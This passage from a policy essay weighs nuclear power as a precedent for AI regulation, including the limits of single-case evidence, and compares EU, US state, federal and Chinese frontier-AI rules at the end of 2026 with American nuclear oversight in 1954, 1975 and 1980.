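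Strong rules can therefore come before a disaster, but usually only when the people who must obey them are few, depend on the government or lose little by complying. Legislators could create some of these conditions for AI without waiting for an accident, for instance by requiring approved safety practices of any company that wants government contracts. A legislature that waits for an accident may also choose badly out of fear, as Germany did when it closed nuclear plants after Fukushima and burned more coal as a result.

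### Learning from one technology

Even if AI matched nuclear power perfectly, researchers would have only one case. Hatz reports that several of the historians she reviews raise this worry, including Ord, who notes that nobody can rerun history without a particular decision.

A single success proves very little. Suppose that a person thinks it equally likely that strict regulation works and that it does nothing. If it works, a dangerous technology has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and if it does nothing, the chance is 70%. After seeing one strictly regulated technology avoid disaster, the person should raise the probability that regulation works from 50% to

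0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%.

Five independent technologies with the same good result would raise the probability only to 66%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between 80% and 70% would be a large benefit, and one case provides little evidence of it.

People also tend to choose nuclear power as a precedent for AI because governments regulated it so heavily. Supporters of regulation may then wrongly credit the rules for every year without a meltdown, and opponents may wrongly blame them for every unbuilt reactor. Neither group can observe an American nuclear industry without an NRC. The most useful comparisons for judging nuclear rules were within the industry, such as those between sold and unsold reactors, or between St. Lucie and more expensive plants under the same regulator.

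Choosing a different technology does not remove the problem. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, would belong with information technologies, and that strategists should study how states controlled those or failed to. But governments mostly left information technology alone, so studying only that field would yield mostly examples of light rules. Vermeer avoids this by comparing four dissimilar technologies, but his sample has its own bias, since he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules.

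### AI rules at the end of 2026

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The European Union has the strongest domestic powers in the West. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with sales of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of California's frontier AI law. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission about these models but do not need its approval.

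California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. No federal law requires a licence for a frontier model, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. China comes closer to licensing. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many public AI services with the government before launching them, though the required tests focus on the content the services produce, including political content.

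The table compares American nuclear power at three dates with frontier AI in the United States and the EU.

| | Nuclear, 1954 | Nuclear, 1975 | Nuclear, 1980 | Frontier AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | No commercial reactors | More than 50 reactors | About 70 reactors | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Permission before use | AEC licence | NRC licence | NRC licence | None |
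| Regulator | The AEC, also the promoter | The NRC | The NRC | The European Commission and American states |
| Inspection | The AEC had the power | Visiting inspectors | Resident inspectors at most sites | The Commission can test models; some companies have promised to admit evaluators |
| Fault reports | No plants to report on | Compulsory, but nobody compared them well | Compulsory, with an NRC office to study them | Compulsory for some incidents in the EU and California |
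| Accident insurance | Not required | Required, with liability capped | Required, with liability capped | Not required |
| Industry peer review | None | None | INPO | Companies share some information but do not inspect one another |

AI governance today does not match nuclear governance in any one of these years. Its fault reporting resembles that of 1975, and the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is in some ways like the NRC's power to close a plant. But the US Congress required a licence three years before the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear power station opened, while AI reached hundreds of millions of people without one. A regulator that introduced licences now would have to decide what to do about the models already in use.

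The last column also makes AI oversight look more complete than it is, because it combines separate governments. An American developer faces the Commission's strongest powers only if it puts a model on the European market. Those powers may not cover a model it keeps for its own research, and the White House accord is voluntary.
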